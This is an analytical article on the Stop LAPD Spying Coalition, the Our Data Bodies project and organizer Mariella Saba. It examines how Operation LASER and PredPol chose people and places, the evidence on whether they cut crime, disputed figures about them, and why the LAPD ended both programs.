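# Our Data Bodies in Los Angeles and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition

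## Who are Our Data Bodies, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and Mariella Saba?

Our Data Bodies (ODB) is a research and organizing project that interviewed residents of poor and heavily policed neighborhoods in three American cities about the data that governments and companies collect on them. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is a community group that campaigns to end surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). Mariella Saba, an organizer in Los Angeles, worked in both. The coalition fought Operation LASER and PredPol, two programs that used past police data to choose people and places for police attention. The LAPD ended LASER in April 2019 and PredPol in April 2020. The overlap between the two groups matters because ODB wanted its research to be useful to organizers. The Los Angeles organizers got what they were asking for, but it is harder to determine whether the research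 contributed.

### Our Data Bodies

ODB began as a three-year study of how low-income adults experience digital privacy. The London School of Economics' project page, *Our Data Bodies*, describes a planned national survey and fieldwork in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles, where grassroots organizations would work with the academic investigators. The team wanted to know how data systems affect people who are leaving prison, looking for housing or applying for public assistance. By the summer of 2018, after three years of work, it had completed nearly 135 long interviews, as Petty, Saba and colleagues (2018) reported in *Reclaiming our data*. That puts the start in 2015, but *Our Data Bodies*, a profile by the Canadian arts center InterAccess, gives 2016.

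Five people ran the project in those years, and only some of them were academics. The Allied Media Conference's *Power Not Paranoia!* (2017), the program entry for a session all five presented, lists their other posts. Tawana Petty directed the data justice program at the Detroit Community Technology Project. Tamika Lewis was an organizer and artist in Charlotte, attached to the Center for Community Transitions. Seeta Peña Gangadharan worked at the London School of Economics, and Virginia Eubanks taught political science at the University at Albany and wrote *Automating Inequality*, on how high-tech tools profile and punish the poor. Saba was the fifth. Data for Black Lives, which later employed Petty, calls her a co-founder of ODB.

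Our Data Bodies received funding from the Digital Trust Foundation, the Institute of International Education, the Media Democracy Fund and the Mozilla Foundation. Facebook had set up the Digital Trust Foundation after a class action lawsuit, so a project critical of corporate data collection got part of its budget from a company whose business depends on it.

ODB still exists, in a different form. Allied Media Projects, a Detroit nonprofit that sponsors ODB, was inviting donations to it in 2026 on its page *Our Data Bodies*. InterAccess describes ODB as a collective of four people in the United States, Britain and South Africa. The group's last dated publication appears to be *Tracked & Targeted* (Gangadharan, Arberry and colleagues, 2023), a study of surveillance in Amazon warehouses. Its authors include Saba but not Petty or Eubanks. The study is based on 21 interviews with current and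 former workers, according to Economic Security Project's *Tracked and Targeted* (2024). The reading list for the LA County Department of Arts and Culture's *Intro to Data Justice Workshop* (2025) includes three older ODB publications.

### The coalition

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is the older group, dating from 2011. It works out of the Los Angeles Community Action Network (LA CAN), an organization of poor and homeless residents in Skid Row, a downtown neighborhood with many police and many people living on the street. LA CAN also receives tax-exempt donations on the coalition's behalf. Volunteers do most of the coalition's work, and it says it answers first to the people most exposed to police violence. In 2015 its members included formerly incarcerated people, students, immigrants, artists, academics and lawyers, as well as organizations such as the Youth Justice Coalition. It used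 to hold open meetings on the first Monday of each month and now holds them every Tuesday evening on Zoom, according to its home page, *Building community power to abolish the police state*. In April 2026 it was campaigning against license plate cameras, according to Ban the Cams' *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition Leads the Charge to End LAPD Collaborations* (2026).

Khan and Ugarte's *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (2023) is an interview in which Hamid Khan, one of the coalition's founders, describes how it began. Khan, an immigrant from Pakistan, had organized taxi workers and founded the South Asian Network in 1990. He was worried about how quickly local police were adopting counterterrorism methods, and as he was leaving that group in 2010, he approached friends who organized among Black residents, immigrants, young people, queer and trans people and low-wage workers. Before going public,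 the organizers spent six to eight months on the street and in focus groups, asking day laborers, undocumented immigrants, homeless people and others what surveillance meant to them and what it was like to be a suspect.

Those conversations changed how the group talked about surveillance. Khan came to think that privacy and constitutional rights were only a small part of the issue, and he began to define surveillance as gathering information "with the intent to cause harm." The first town hall followed in 2012 and drew more than 250 people, he recalled in LSE's *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition*. This account relies on a founder's memory, in part of events more than a decade earlier. The Intercept reported in 2016 that such meetings began in the summer of 2011, but it also relied on Khan.

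### Suspicious activity reporting

The group's first target was a program called suspicious activity reporting. The LAPD's *Special Order No. 11* (2008) required every employee who learned of certain kinds of behavior to investigate and report them, whether or not anyone had committed a crime. The list included acquiring explosives and smuggling contraband through a checkpoint, but also ordinary, lawful acts such as using binoculars, taking notes, asking a guard about hours of operation, and taking pictures "with no apparent esthetic value." When officers had not identified a definite crime, they could not call the person they had observed a suspect, so they recorded that person as an "involved party." If they also could not identify a target, they listed the City of Los Angeles as the victim.

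The LAPD later narrowed the list to 16 types of activity. It also warned officers that nine of these were generally protected by the First Amendment and shouldn't be reported without further facts. But officers still had to report some activity that wasn't a crime. The LAPD's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* (2019), a lesson plan for officers, opens with security guards who notice a man and a woman photographing the entrances, exits and security positions of an important site. The model answer is that no crime has occurred and that officers must file a report.

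The report goes from the station to the Major Crimes Division, where staff either affirm it or declare it unfounded. They send affirmed reports to a regional intelligence center, which can pass them to the FBI and share them with police across the country. To qualify, the behavior must be "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or related crime. Khan objects that this standard lets police speculate, because it requires less than the reasonable suspicion an officer needs to detain someone. He is right that the standard is lower. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports 2022* (2024) describes three cases in which police saw no need to contact the person named in the file, in part because they had no reasonable suspicion of a crime.

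A man named Huerta, who was working with the coalition, told The Nation that officers followed him as he biked away from a spot where people were skateboarding, stopped him, questioned him about his camera and demanded identification. He said he then saw the words "Suspicious Activity Report" at the top of the sheet they were filling out.

The LAPD collected 215 suspicious activity reports in the year to June 2014, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports, Fiscal Year 2013/2014* (2015). It sent 161 of them to the intelligence center, 20 of those mainly for photography. The Inspector General thought six of the 161 should not have been sent, and found no constitutional problem in the 50 cases where officers had met the person concerned. The coalition pointed out that over 30 percent of reports concerned Black people,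 who made up less than 10 percent of the city's population. According to Khan, the LAPD answered that the total was small. Members of the public had started 81 percent of the reports in the 2013/14 review, so the disparity is probably due partly to whom residents find suspicious, as well as to officers. Khan counts neighbors watching neighbors as surveillance too.

The program has since shrunk from 246 reports in 2015 to 22 in 2023. In *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities*, the coalition takes some of the credit. The Inspector General does not list activism among the possible reasons, which include a rule that officers must consult the specialist unit before writing a report, better public understanding of what terrorism looks like, and people reporting directly to the FBI. But the rule took effect only in January 2020, and the yearly count had fallen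 to 73 by 2019, so the rule can't explain most of the decline. That earlier drop has no settled explanation, and pressure from the coalition may well have contributed.

### Abolition or oversight

The coalition never asked for the program to be improved. Khan told the London School of Economics, "We are not here to reform the system," and he said of going to court, "We've had enough lawsuits." Shakeer Rahman, another member, argued that if organizers attack a single program, officials can agree that it is bad, drop it, and return with a replacement that avoids the criticism and lasts longer. The coalition therefore targets all the institutions behind a program, including universities, property developers and nonprofits.

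This brought it into conflict with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), although the ACLU of Southern California had also criticized suspicious activity reporting for treating lawful acts such as photography as suspicious. In November 2014, the ACLU's California affiliates published a model ordinance under which local governments would oversee police surveillance. Through a public records request, the coalition obtained emails showing that Peter Bibring, an ACLU lawyer, had asked an LAPD deputy chief for comments on the draft that October. The coalition complained that community groups heard about the ordinance only when it was released and they were asked to sign on. In its *Open Letter to ACLU* (2015), the coalition joined LA CAN and three other groups in demanding that the ACLU abandon the proposal.

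The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition objects to the oversight laws themselves, so better manners would not have settled the dispute. It made the case at length in *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020). Under an oversight law, police describe their tools and policies, and the public or its representatives respond. The coalition argues that police control the facts and the agenda throughout, while the people under the heaviest surveillance have the least influence. Afterward, police can claim that the community consented. The coalition's main example is New York's POST Act, which gives residents 45 days to comment on a policy the police have written and requires the police only to consider the comments.

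The coalition is also dissatisfied with laws that require a hearing and a vote. It has long experience with the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that governs the LAPD, and believes such boards represent the people who benefit from policing. It wants outright bans, for instance on police surveillance of faces, movement and association. These bans would still require legislation, a route Khan is impatient with, but they would leave officials nothing to administer.

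The ACLU first objected to the secrecy of police surveillance. In *ACLU Launches CA Campaign to Curb Surveillance*, its announcement of the 2014 ordinance, the ACLU of Southern California calculated that California's cities and counties had spent more than $60 million on surveillance technology. Only five of the 90 communities it studied had held a public debate each time they introduced a new tool. Federal grants let police bypass the city councils that would normally question the cost. "The public has a right to know how they're being policed," Bibring said. Four years later the ACLU backed a state bill, SB 1186, that required public debate and a vote by local elected leaders before police acquired new surveillance technology. Matt Cagle, an attorney with the ACLU of Northern California, said in a statement published by the ACLU of Southern California that the bill would give all Californians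 "a seat at the table." The ACLU of Wisconsin explains that such laws still allow surveillance technology, "but only after a rigorous, transparent, public review" in which people can reject a harmful use. It counts 26 jurisdictions that have adopted them.

SB 1186 died in a committee of the State Assembly in August 2018. The coalition says that it mobilized communities across California to defeat the bill. The Tenth Amendment Center (2018), which had supported the bill, thought that opposition from law enforcement was the likely cause, and noted that sheriffs' and peace officers' associations had lobbied against it. This is a problem for the coalition's argument that such laws make police stronger, because police lobbies do not usually fight laws that do so. The ACLU also had community support, since Black Lives Matter Sacramento and Color of Change both endorsed the bill. But the coalition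 had watched the city's governing bodies approve drones over what it called overwhelming community opposition, and taking part in such decisions does communities little good if the vote always goes against them. Counting how often councils under these laws refuse a tool that the police want would help greatly to settle the dispute.

### Mariella Saba

The clearest evidence that Saba had a role in both groups is the 2017 program of the Allied Media Conference, an annual gathering of media makers and organizers. The program lists Saba's affiliation as "Our Data Bodies Project/Stop LAPD Spying Coalition." This shows that Saba publicly represented both groups, but not that they had a formal partnership. The session was called Power Not Paranoia, which is also the name of a community defense framework that Saba developed in Los Angeles and ODB used in its teaching.

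The same program describes Saba as a cultural worker, community organizer and healing arts practitioner who uses popular education, in which people study their own situation together. Saba explained how healing relates to a campaign about police databases in a 2016 interview with MIT CoLab, a center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Resist, a funder of activist groups, carried the interview on its site. Saba said that the LAPD recruits many people of color, and that the work gives them a steady wage but damages them and uses them to lock up their own people. Saba wanted to help them "let go of those badges," and regarded violence as something the whole community had to clear and heal.

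Saba was also filming the police. Watch the Watchers, which the coalition launched with LA CAN on May Day 2014, trains people to record officers at marches and protests, especially their use of surveillance. At a march in Boyle Heights, a neighborhood east of downtown, Saba and two companions planned to get a single shot of a line of bicycle officers and leave, but they started talking with the officers instead. One of the companions asked an officer what he had under his bulletproof vest, and he answered, "a heart." He handed Saba a flyer asking people to phone in suspicious behavior, so Saba asked about suspicious activity reporting. A second officer grew angry and said he was done, and the women reminded him to breathe. The first kept talking, and they told him he was carrying the weapons and taking the risks for a department that did not care about him.

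Saba had started ending these encounters, including this one with a 21-year-old officer, by asking "How young are you?" to remind officers that they still had time to do something else.

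## How did Operation LASER and PredPol choose people and places, and did they work?

Police analysts chose most of the people and places that Operation LASER targeted, while PredPol used a formula to choose only places. Much of what the public knows about both programs comes from an audit the coalition had asked for, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

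The LAPD designed LASER with a research company, Justice & Security Strategies, using about $900,000 in federal grants. It started in September 2011 in Newton, one of the department's 21 geographic areas, and by 2018 it had spread to 16 of them. The designers compared it to laser surgery, saying police would "extract" violent offenders and leave the surrounding neighborhood unharmed. At first this seems to have meant arresting people, but the LAPD later talked more about deterring them.

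### The Chronic Offender Program

Every day, analysts in each area read arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards (which officers fill out on people they stop), looking for violence or guns. When someone's records stood out, an analyst did a "workup," looking that person up in software made by Palantir, a data-mining company. The software searched several police databases at once, including criminal histories and past arrests. It also pulled data from license plate readers and social media, according to The Intercept.

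The analyst then gave the person points. Here is how the October 2017 rules would apply to an invented man on probation whom the LAPD considers a gang member, and who has one recent arrest for an unarmed robbery.

| Factor | Points under the 2017 rules | Invented man |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Violent-crime arrests in the last two years | 5 each | 5 (one arrest) |
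| Incidents involving a gun in the last two years | 5 each | 0 |
| "Quality police contacts" in the last two years | 1 each | 4 (four contacts) |
| Total | | 19 |

A second robbery arrest would raise his score to 24. Under the original rules it would have added nothing, because he got the same 5 points however many violent crimes were on his record. The LAPD had no written rules for handling arrests that prosecutors had rejected, deciding who was a gang member, or defining a "quality" contact. Staff told the Inspector General that the term meant a field interview card that mentioned an incident with a gun.

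A person with 19 points might or might not make the list, because Operation LASER had no minimum score. Each area listed the 12 people with the most points and kept 5 to 10 more as backups, so even an area with little violence had to name 12 "chronic offenders."

The analyst then made a bulletin with the person's photograph, address, vehicles, arrests and recent police contacts, for officers to see at roll call and in their cars. The area's commander approved the list and assigned officers to each person. The LAPD recommended that these officers send the person a letter, check for warrants and parole violations, and knock on the person's door to offer services. The officers had to report back every two weeks.

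The approved bulletin carried a warning that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop or an arrest. The LAPD's other instructions were vaguer. Officers who saw a listed person "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go, if appropriate," and these stops should be legal "in many situations." The Inspector General pointed out that such stops must be legal in all situations.

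Practice varied widely among stations. Of the eight stations the Inspector General's staff visited, five took informal suggestions from officers about whom to list, and two did not use points at all. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Four of the eight sent letters. Two did nothing further about the people they had listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact the people on its list every day.

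### LASER Zones

To choose places, an analyst mapped violent and gun-related crime and drew a box around the densest clusters, favoring busy commercial streets. The commander could accept, change or reject the box. The resulting zone was meant to last at least nine months, and the LAPD had 40 zones in December 2018. Officers also picked out "anchor points," sites they connected with the crime. The LAPD suggested remedies for these sites ranging from redesigning them to evicting people.

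Patrol officers were supposed to spend their spare time in the zones, at the hours when crime had been worst. The LAPD called this time "dosage" and measured it mainly with GPS units in the cars. It recorded 138,498 hours in 2018, but 51 percent of that came from cars that were out of service. The LAPD argued that even an empty parked car deters crime. However, three zones contained police facilities, so cars parked there counted as dosage too. Officers in service spent an average of 4.6 hours a day in each zone, much of it answering calls. The stops and extra patrols they started themselves took about 30 minutes.

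### PredPol's formula

PredPol used three facts about each past crime: its type, its place and its time. It had no data on individuals. Its developers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divided the map into square boxes and calculated a rate of crime for each:

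λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box n at time t.
- μₙ is the box's background rate, which is high if the box had a lot of crime over the past year.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the box, and Σ adds up the effects of all the earlier crimes.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.
- ω is the speed at which that effect fades, and e is the constant 2.718.

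Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A car theft triples the box's rate to 0.03, and a week later the rate has fallen to about 0.02. Nobody can observe which crimes set off others, so the software estimates this. It starts with guesses for the three values, calculates the probability that an earlier crime set off each one, uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats until the values barely change.

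In the 2011 to 2013 trial, the software ran every morning on a year of crime reports and marked the 20 highest-ranked boxes in each police division. By 2019 the LAPD was using ten years of data and predicting only vehicle theft and burglary or theft from vehicles. Officers got new maps for each 12-hour period and visited the boxes when they had time.

Sources disagree about the size of a PredPol box. Mohler and colleagues give 150 by 150 meters, or about 492 feet on a side, which is close to the 500 by 500 feet in later studies. That is nearly six acres, or roughly a city block. The Inspector General's "500 square foot area" would be a square about 22 feet across, and The Intercept's "150 square-meter areas" would be about 40 feet across. Both seem to have confused the length of a side with the area.

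### Did LASER reduce crime?

The best evidence for LASER comes from its first full year in Newton. Homicides there fell from 39 in 2010 and 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, when violent crime overall fell by 19 percent. Justice & Security Strategies compared Newton with 18 other areas, where it found no significant drop in violent crime. Newton's drop is unlikely to be just a return to normal after one bad year, because homicides had been high for two years running. But the company had helped design LASER and earned about $413,000 from it, and homicides in a single area can vary widely for other reasons. The Inspector General knew of no later study, in Newton or anywhere else.

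The Inspector General's own figures are much less impressive. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent outside them, a difference too small to credit to the program. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six. Newton did well again, as dosage rose by 30 percent and violent crime fell by 23 percent. But across the city, dosage in the last quarter of 2018 was 17 percent lower than a year earlier, and violent crime in the zones still fell by 9 percent.

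Nobody could say whether listing chronic offenders reduced crime, and the list was poor. When the LAPD suspended the database in August 2018, it listed 637 people, 234 of them active. Zero points were recorded for 112 entries. Only 255 people had detailed scores, and of those, 44 percent had one violent-crime arrest or none and about half had no gun-related arrests. Some may have had older arrests, since the 2017 rules counted only two years, but a program meant to find the most violent people in each area should have done better.

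The effect on the people listed is also uncertain. Nearly 30 percent had no updates in the database, and officers failed to find the people they looked for about 70 percent of the time. The Inspector General found only one complaint that appeared to stem from being listed. That isn't very reassuring, because half the stations visited sent no letters and people can't complain about a list they don't know they are on. For about half the recorded activity, the office could not tell whether LASER had prompted it. Jamie Garcia, a coalition organizer, objected in MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* that the review ignored the program's effect on people's rights, saying, "This is 10 years of people's lives that they have been screwing with."

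### Did PredPol reduce crime?

PredPol had a better test. Over 510 days in three LAPD divisions, Mohler and colleagues had the software and a human analyst each mark boxes on a map every day, then chose at random which map officers would get. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. In Southwest Division, 4.7 percent of crimes fell in the software's boxes and 2.1 percent in the analyst's, each measured on days when officers did not have that map. Both shares are low, but the boxes covered only about 1.3 percent of the division.

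The trial's best-known result is a 7.4 percent reduction in crime, or 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58. The researchers got this figure by comparing days when officers spent more time in the software's boxes with days when they spent less. They had randomized the maps but not the patrol time. Officers visited the boxes when they were not answering calls, so a high-crime day could leave less time for patrol, which would make patrol look more effective than it was. Patrols using the analysts' maps were associated with a 3.5 percent reduction that was not statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, conceded that the data were not precise enough to show that the software's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' maps did.

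Of the seven people who wrote up the trial, two, Mohler and Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, and five held stock in it. Another was an LAPD commander. They disclosed their stakes, and these ties do not make the result wrong, but an independent trial would have been very valuable.

Officers later used PredPol differently than they had in the trial, when the mean stop lasted about 20 minutes. GPS records for January 2019 show 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, 74 percent of which lasted less than a minute. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because officers in the trial logged their own stops, while the GPS units recorded every car that drove through a box. Many of the 2019 "visits" were probably cars on their way somewhere else. The Inspector General tried to compare patrol time with vehicle crime but gave up on any detailed analysis because the LAPD's two tracking systems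 disagreed too much. For Harbor Area in 2018, one system recorded 9 hours and the other 373.

### The feedback loop

The coalition mainly objected that the programs created a "racist feedback loop." Police produced more records in the places they watched most, and the programs then used those records to send officers back to the same people and places.

The Chronic Offender Program's scoring could create a feedback loop. A stop could produce a field interview card, which could add a point to someone's score and keep them on a list of people for officers to seek out. Dennis Kato, an LAPD deputy chief, told The Intercept, "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list," and admitted that this was not ideal. It is harder to say how often this happened. A contact was worth only one point, and most people with detailed scores had fewer than five, although several had between 20 and 45.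 The LAPD later proposed to stop counting contacts and gang membership. LASER Zones were probably less prone to this loop, since victims and witnesses report many shootings and robberies, but some gun crimes, such as illegal possession, are discovered mainly when officers search people.

The case against PredPol is weaker on this point. A 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that its algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods in Oakland, but the simulation used drug crime records, which depend heavily on where police look. In Los Angeles, PredPol used burglaries and vehicle crimes, which victims usually report. Extra patrols do not automatically lead to more of those reports, and they lead to fewer if they deter thieves.

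Even without a feedback loop, PredPol could send police disproportionately to some neighborhoods. The Markup (2021) analyzed 5.9 million predictions that the company had left unsecured online, covering 38 jurisdictions, including Los Angeles from February 2018 to April 2020. In 32 of the 38, the most-targeted neighborhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In one mostly white part of Los Angeles's Northridge neighborhood, every prediction fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino. Real differences in reported crime could produce this pattern, as could biased records. The Markup also found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data.

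Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days with the software's map and days with the analyst's. The share of Black and Latino people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the software's boxes, but those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts did, but it cannot show that either was fair. The comparison also leaves out stops that did not end in arrest, and a slow feedback loop would be hard to see in a trial of several months.

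Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) tested the feedback loop in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols, adding the crimes that simulated officers detected to the next day's data. They compared PredPol's model with two versions of hot spots policing, which sends officers wherever past crime was densest. Across eight scenarios, PredPol was usually the most accurate, and in five it divided police most evenly between Black and white neighborhoods. But the gaps between individual neighborhoods grew in all eight under PredPol, usually faster than under the older methods, so its advantage might not last. Its patrols drifted toward Black neighborhoods when the simulation used records of aggravated assault, but mostly toward white ones when it used records of all crimes.

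The simulation has limits that matter for Los Angeles. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, gave every neighborhood the same reporting rate, did not let patrols deter anyone, and did not test vehicle crime separately. They do show that PredPol's model can produce a feedback loop and that replacing it with a simple crime map would not remove the problem.

### Disputed figures

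The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the Inspector General disagree about how many of the people LASER targeted were Black. The coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* says nearly half were. The Inspector General counted 72 Black people among 233 active entries after removing a duplicate, or 31 percent. Another 53 percent were Latino. The database did not record race, so the Inspector General's office looked up each active person, but not the people in the 403 inactive entries. Both figures could be right if the coalition was counting everyone ever listed. About 58 percent of the inactive entries would then have to be Black to bring the whole database to 48 percent. The coalition's essay names no source for its number, so the 31 percent is the safer figure for the active list.

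Even 31 percent is more than three times the Black share of the city's population. The Inspector General instead compared the list with arrests for violent crime, where the Black share was 34 percent. Which comparison is fairer depends on how much one trusts arrests as a measure of who commits violence, and the coalition doesn't trust them.

The coalition also says a fifth of the people labeled chronic offenders had no prior arrests or police contact. This figure may come from the 112 entries with zero points, 18 percent of the database. If so, it is a misreading. The Inspector General thought those people had no points because some stations never calculated any.

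The coalition says the LAPD killed six men and boys in or near LASER Zones in six months of 2016. The Inspector General found no serious use of force connected with LASER, but looked only at the people in the database, not at everyone in the zones. Both accounts could be true, and a death near a zone does not by itself show that the program led to it.

The Inspector General concluded that anchor points were mostly businesses and that the data raised no concern about police targeting residences. But eight of the 77 anchor points listed in the review's appendix were places where people live or sleep: an apartment, a motel, a hotel, three shelters and two homeless encampments. The LAPD's materials mentioned eviction as a possible strategy, although evictions generally did not appear in the database.

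The coalition used other records for its 2021 report, *Automating Banishment*, which draws on hundreds of LAPD documents, including patrol maps, mission sheets and emails, according to WRAP (2021). In an excerpt in Black Agenda Report, the coalition says it obtained and analyzed some of its records only after the programs had ended. The report also covers the Citywide Nuisance Abatement Program, under which the City Attorney sues property owners. The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project's *Making Nuisance Neighborhoods* describes court orders under that program that banned named people from buildings and led to evictions. These nuisance cases were not part of LASER. To connect the two, someone would have to match LASER's anchor points with the addresses in the City Attorney's lawsuits.

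## How did the coalition campaign against the programs, and why did they end?

The coalition began asking for records in 2017, when Operation LASER was more than five years old and the public still did not know how the LAPD chose people for it. On May 10, Hamid Khan sent the LAPD a request under the California Public Records Act, which entitles people to see most government documents. He asked for the criteria for naming someone a chronic offender, the databases that Palantir searched, the grant applications, and every Chronic Offender Bulletin the LAPD had made.

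The LAPD had ten days to say whether it would release the records, and could take up to 14 more in unusual circumstances. It took nearly four weeks to answer and then asked for the extra 14 days. When Khan wrote again in July, an LAPD employee gave July 29 as the delivery date. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had received nothing by February 13, 2018, when it sued the city, according to its *Verified CPRA Petition*.

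Khan was impatient with lawsuits but evidently made an exception for suits for documents, and the coalition had reason to think this one would work. It had already sued with the National Lawyers Guild over records on suspicious activity reporting, and that case ended in a 2017 settlement. The city had to hand over hundreds of records and pay about $30,000 in attorney fees, the coalition's lawyer said in Government Technology's *Activists File Lawsuit Over LAPD's Predictive Policing Program*.

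By May 2018 the LAPD had released some of the LASER documents, including the October 2017 checklist with the points system. The checklist dated from after the request, so a prompt reply could not have included it. The coalition was still waiting for records on funding and data sources. The case was due for trial in August 2019, four months after LASER ended.

### The 2018 report

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* on May 8, 2018. The report combined police documents with focus groups and a survey, and argued for abolishing policing instead of making it more transparent. Of the about 300 people who answered the survey, 76 percent said police never stopped them, and 2 percent, or about six people, said police stopped them 11 or more times a week.

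The 2 percent figure cannot be true of Los Angeles as a whole. In a city of nearly four million people, it would mean almost 80,000 residents each being stopped at least 11 times a week, or more than 850,000 stops a week. The same report used LAPD data on 484,000 pedestrian stops over two years, which is fewer than 5,000 a week. Vehicle stops and unrecorded stops could account for only part of the difference. The six people may have been stopped unusually often, perhaps because they lived on a street that officers patrol all day, or they may have counted encounters that the LAPD would not call stops.

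The 76 percent figure is more plausible, but it also depends on who answered. The Intercept reported that the respondents came from different neighborhoods, races and age groups, but they were not necessarily a random sample. Even a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The focus groups are good evidence of how residents experienced heavy policing. Asked how often police were around, one resident compared the question to being asked "how many times do I see a bird in the day." Another felt that officers "already know who you are by the time they stop you." But these accounts cannot show that LASER or PredPol was responsible, because residents could not know what had sent an officer to their street.

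The stop data have a similar problem, because they cover July 2012 to June 2014, when LASER operated only in Newton. Black people accounted for 33 percent of the pedestrian stops and 28 percent of arrests in that period, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Officials Promise Review of Tech-Based Policing Methods*. These figures describe the policing that produced the programs' data, but they are little evidence of what the programs themselves did.

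The police documents were probably the part of the report most useful to the campaign. They showed how much LASER depended on the judgment of analysts, who were supposed to consider, for example, whether someone was dealing drugs or "playing chess in the park." The documents also came out while the LAPD was still expanding the program. Deputy Chief Dennis Kato told The Intercept that all of Los Angeles would be using LASER by early 2019.

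### The hearing and the audit

On July 24, 2018, the Board of Police Commissioners held a special meeting on data-driven policing, which the coalition calls the country's first public hearing on the subject. The coalition, the ACLU of Southern California, the Inspector General and LAPD commanders gave presentations. Coalition members held signs with messages like "Crime Data is Racist," according to Resist's *LAPD Officials Defend Predictive Policing as Activists Call for its End* (2018). The LAPD defended its tools, but its chief, Michel Moore, supported an audit.

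On August 14, the commissioners voted unanimously for an audit of the programs. Shane Murphy Goldsmith, who proposed it, wanted to know whether the programs worked and how they affected communities of color. Commissioner Cynthia McClain-Hill won approval for a separate review of the Chronic Offender Bulletins and said she was inclined to discontinue them. The coalition had asked for an audit, but Khan told the board that anything short of dismantling the programs would be "smoke and mirrors."

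Courthouse News reported that the audit would include suspicious activity reporting. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General instead reviewed LASER, PredPol and ELUCD, a platform for surveying public opinion about the police.

That same month, the LAPD suspended the Chronic Offender Program and told stations to stop entering people in its database. The public did not find out until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The Inspector General had not yet done the audit, so it cannot explain the suspension. Public criticism and the commissioners' doubts are much more likely reasons. Some stations had already stopped giving the bulletins to officers, and the Inspector General thought they were responding to community concerns.

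The Inspector General's audit, released on March 12, 2019, found inconsistent selection and poor data. It recommended clearer rules, better training and closer supervision, but did not call for an end to either program. The LAPD was already planning a replacement for the Chronic Offender Program that would tell people they were on the list and let them appeal.

### Why did LASER end?

Moore gave up the chronic offender list first. In an April 5 memo, he said officers would stop using the bulletins and go back to tracking people on parole and those recently released from jail. The Los Angeles Times described the changes as a concession to the audit and to privacy groups, according to the Associated Press (2019).

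Moore still wanted to keep the location-based tools. On April 9, at a commission meeting that protesters disrupted several times, he credited the programs with the lowest crime rates in years and said the algorithms did not use race or gender. Commissioner Dale Bonner asked, "Why not push the pause button?" Moore replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. Bonner compared revising the programs while using them to "working on your car as it drives down the highway," according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*.

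The next day, Moore and other LAPD leaders decided to end LASER. Their spokesman, Josh Rubenstein, told the Los Angeles Times that the data were "inconsistent" and that the department wanted to reassess them. He also said police leaders recognized the concerns of the commissioners and the public. Goldsmith saw the decision as a "recognition that the programs have eroded public trust" and thanked the community members who had raised concerns.

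Rubenstein's explanation fits the audit, and bad data were a problem. But the LAPD had had the audit for four weeks and had been planning to fix the program, as the Inspector General recommended. It dropped LASER only after the commissioners challenged Moore in public. This suggests that the audit gave the LAPD a reason to end the program, but the commissioners' challenge prompted it to act.

The lack of grant money may have made the decision to end LASER easier. By September 2018, the LAPD had spent all but about $400 of the program's two federal grants, according to the Inspector General. But it still planned to add the last five areas in 2019, so the lack of a grant does not seem to have been decisive.

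The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition says it forced the end of LASER, a program that had been about to cover the whole city. The claim is fair if "forced" includes persuading others to apply pressure. The coalition obtained the documents, publicized them and kept the issue before the board for months, but it also needed the help of an auditor and of commissioners. At the April 9 meeting, Khan had called the board "a rubber-stamp commission" and warned Bonner that asking critical questions would make him a target.

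### Why did PredPol end?

PredPol lasted another year. In a memo of April 15, 2020, Moore wrote that the pandemic and the city's financial crisis had led to a freeze on new contracts and an order to cut spending, so the LAPD would stop using the software immediately. Khan did not believe this was the reason. "This was clearly the community rising up," he told BuzzFeed News.

The budget explanation is questionable because dropping PredPol would have saved very little if it was still free in 2020. The Inspector General had written in March 2019 that the company was providing it free. The LAPD did have some indirect costs, such as a PredPol dashboard inside its Palantir software, but it had not separated these from the rest of the Palantir contract.

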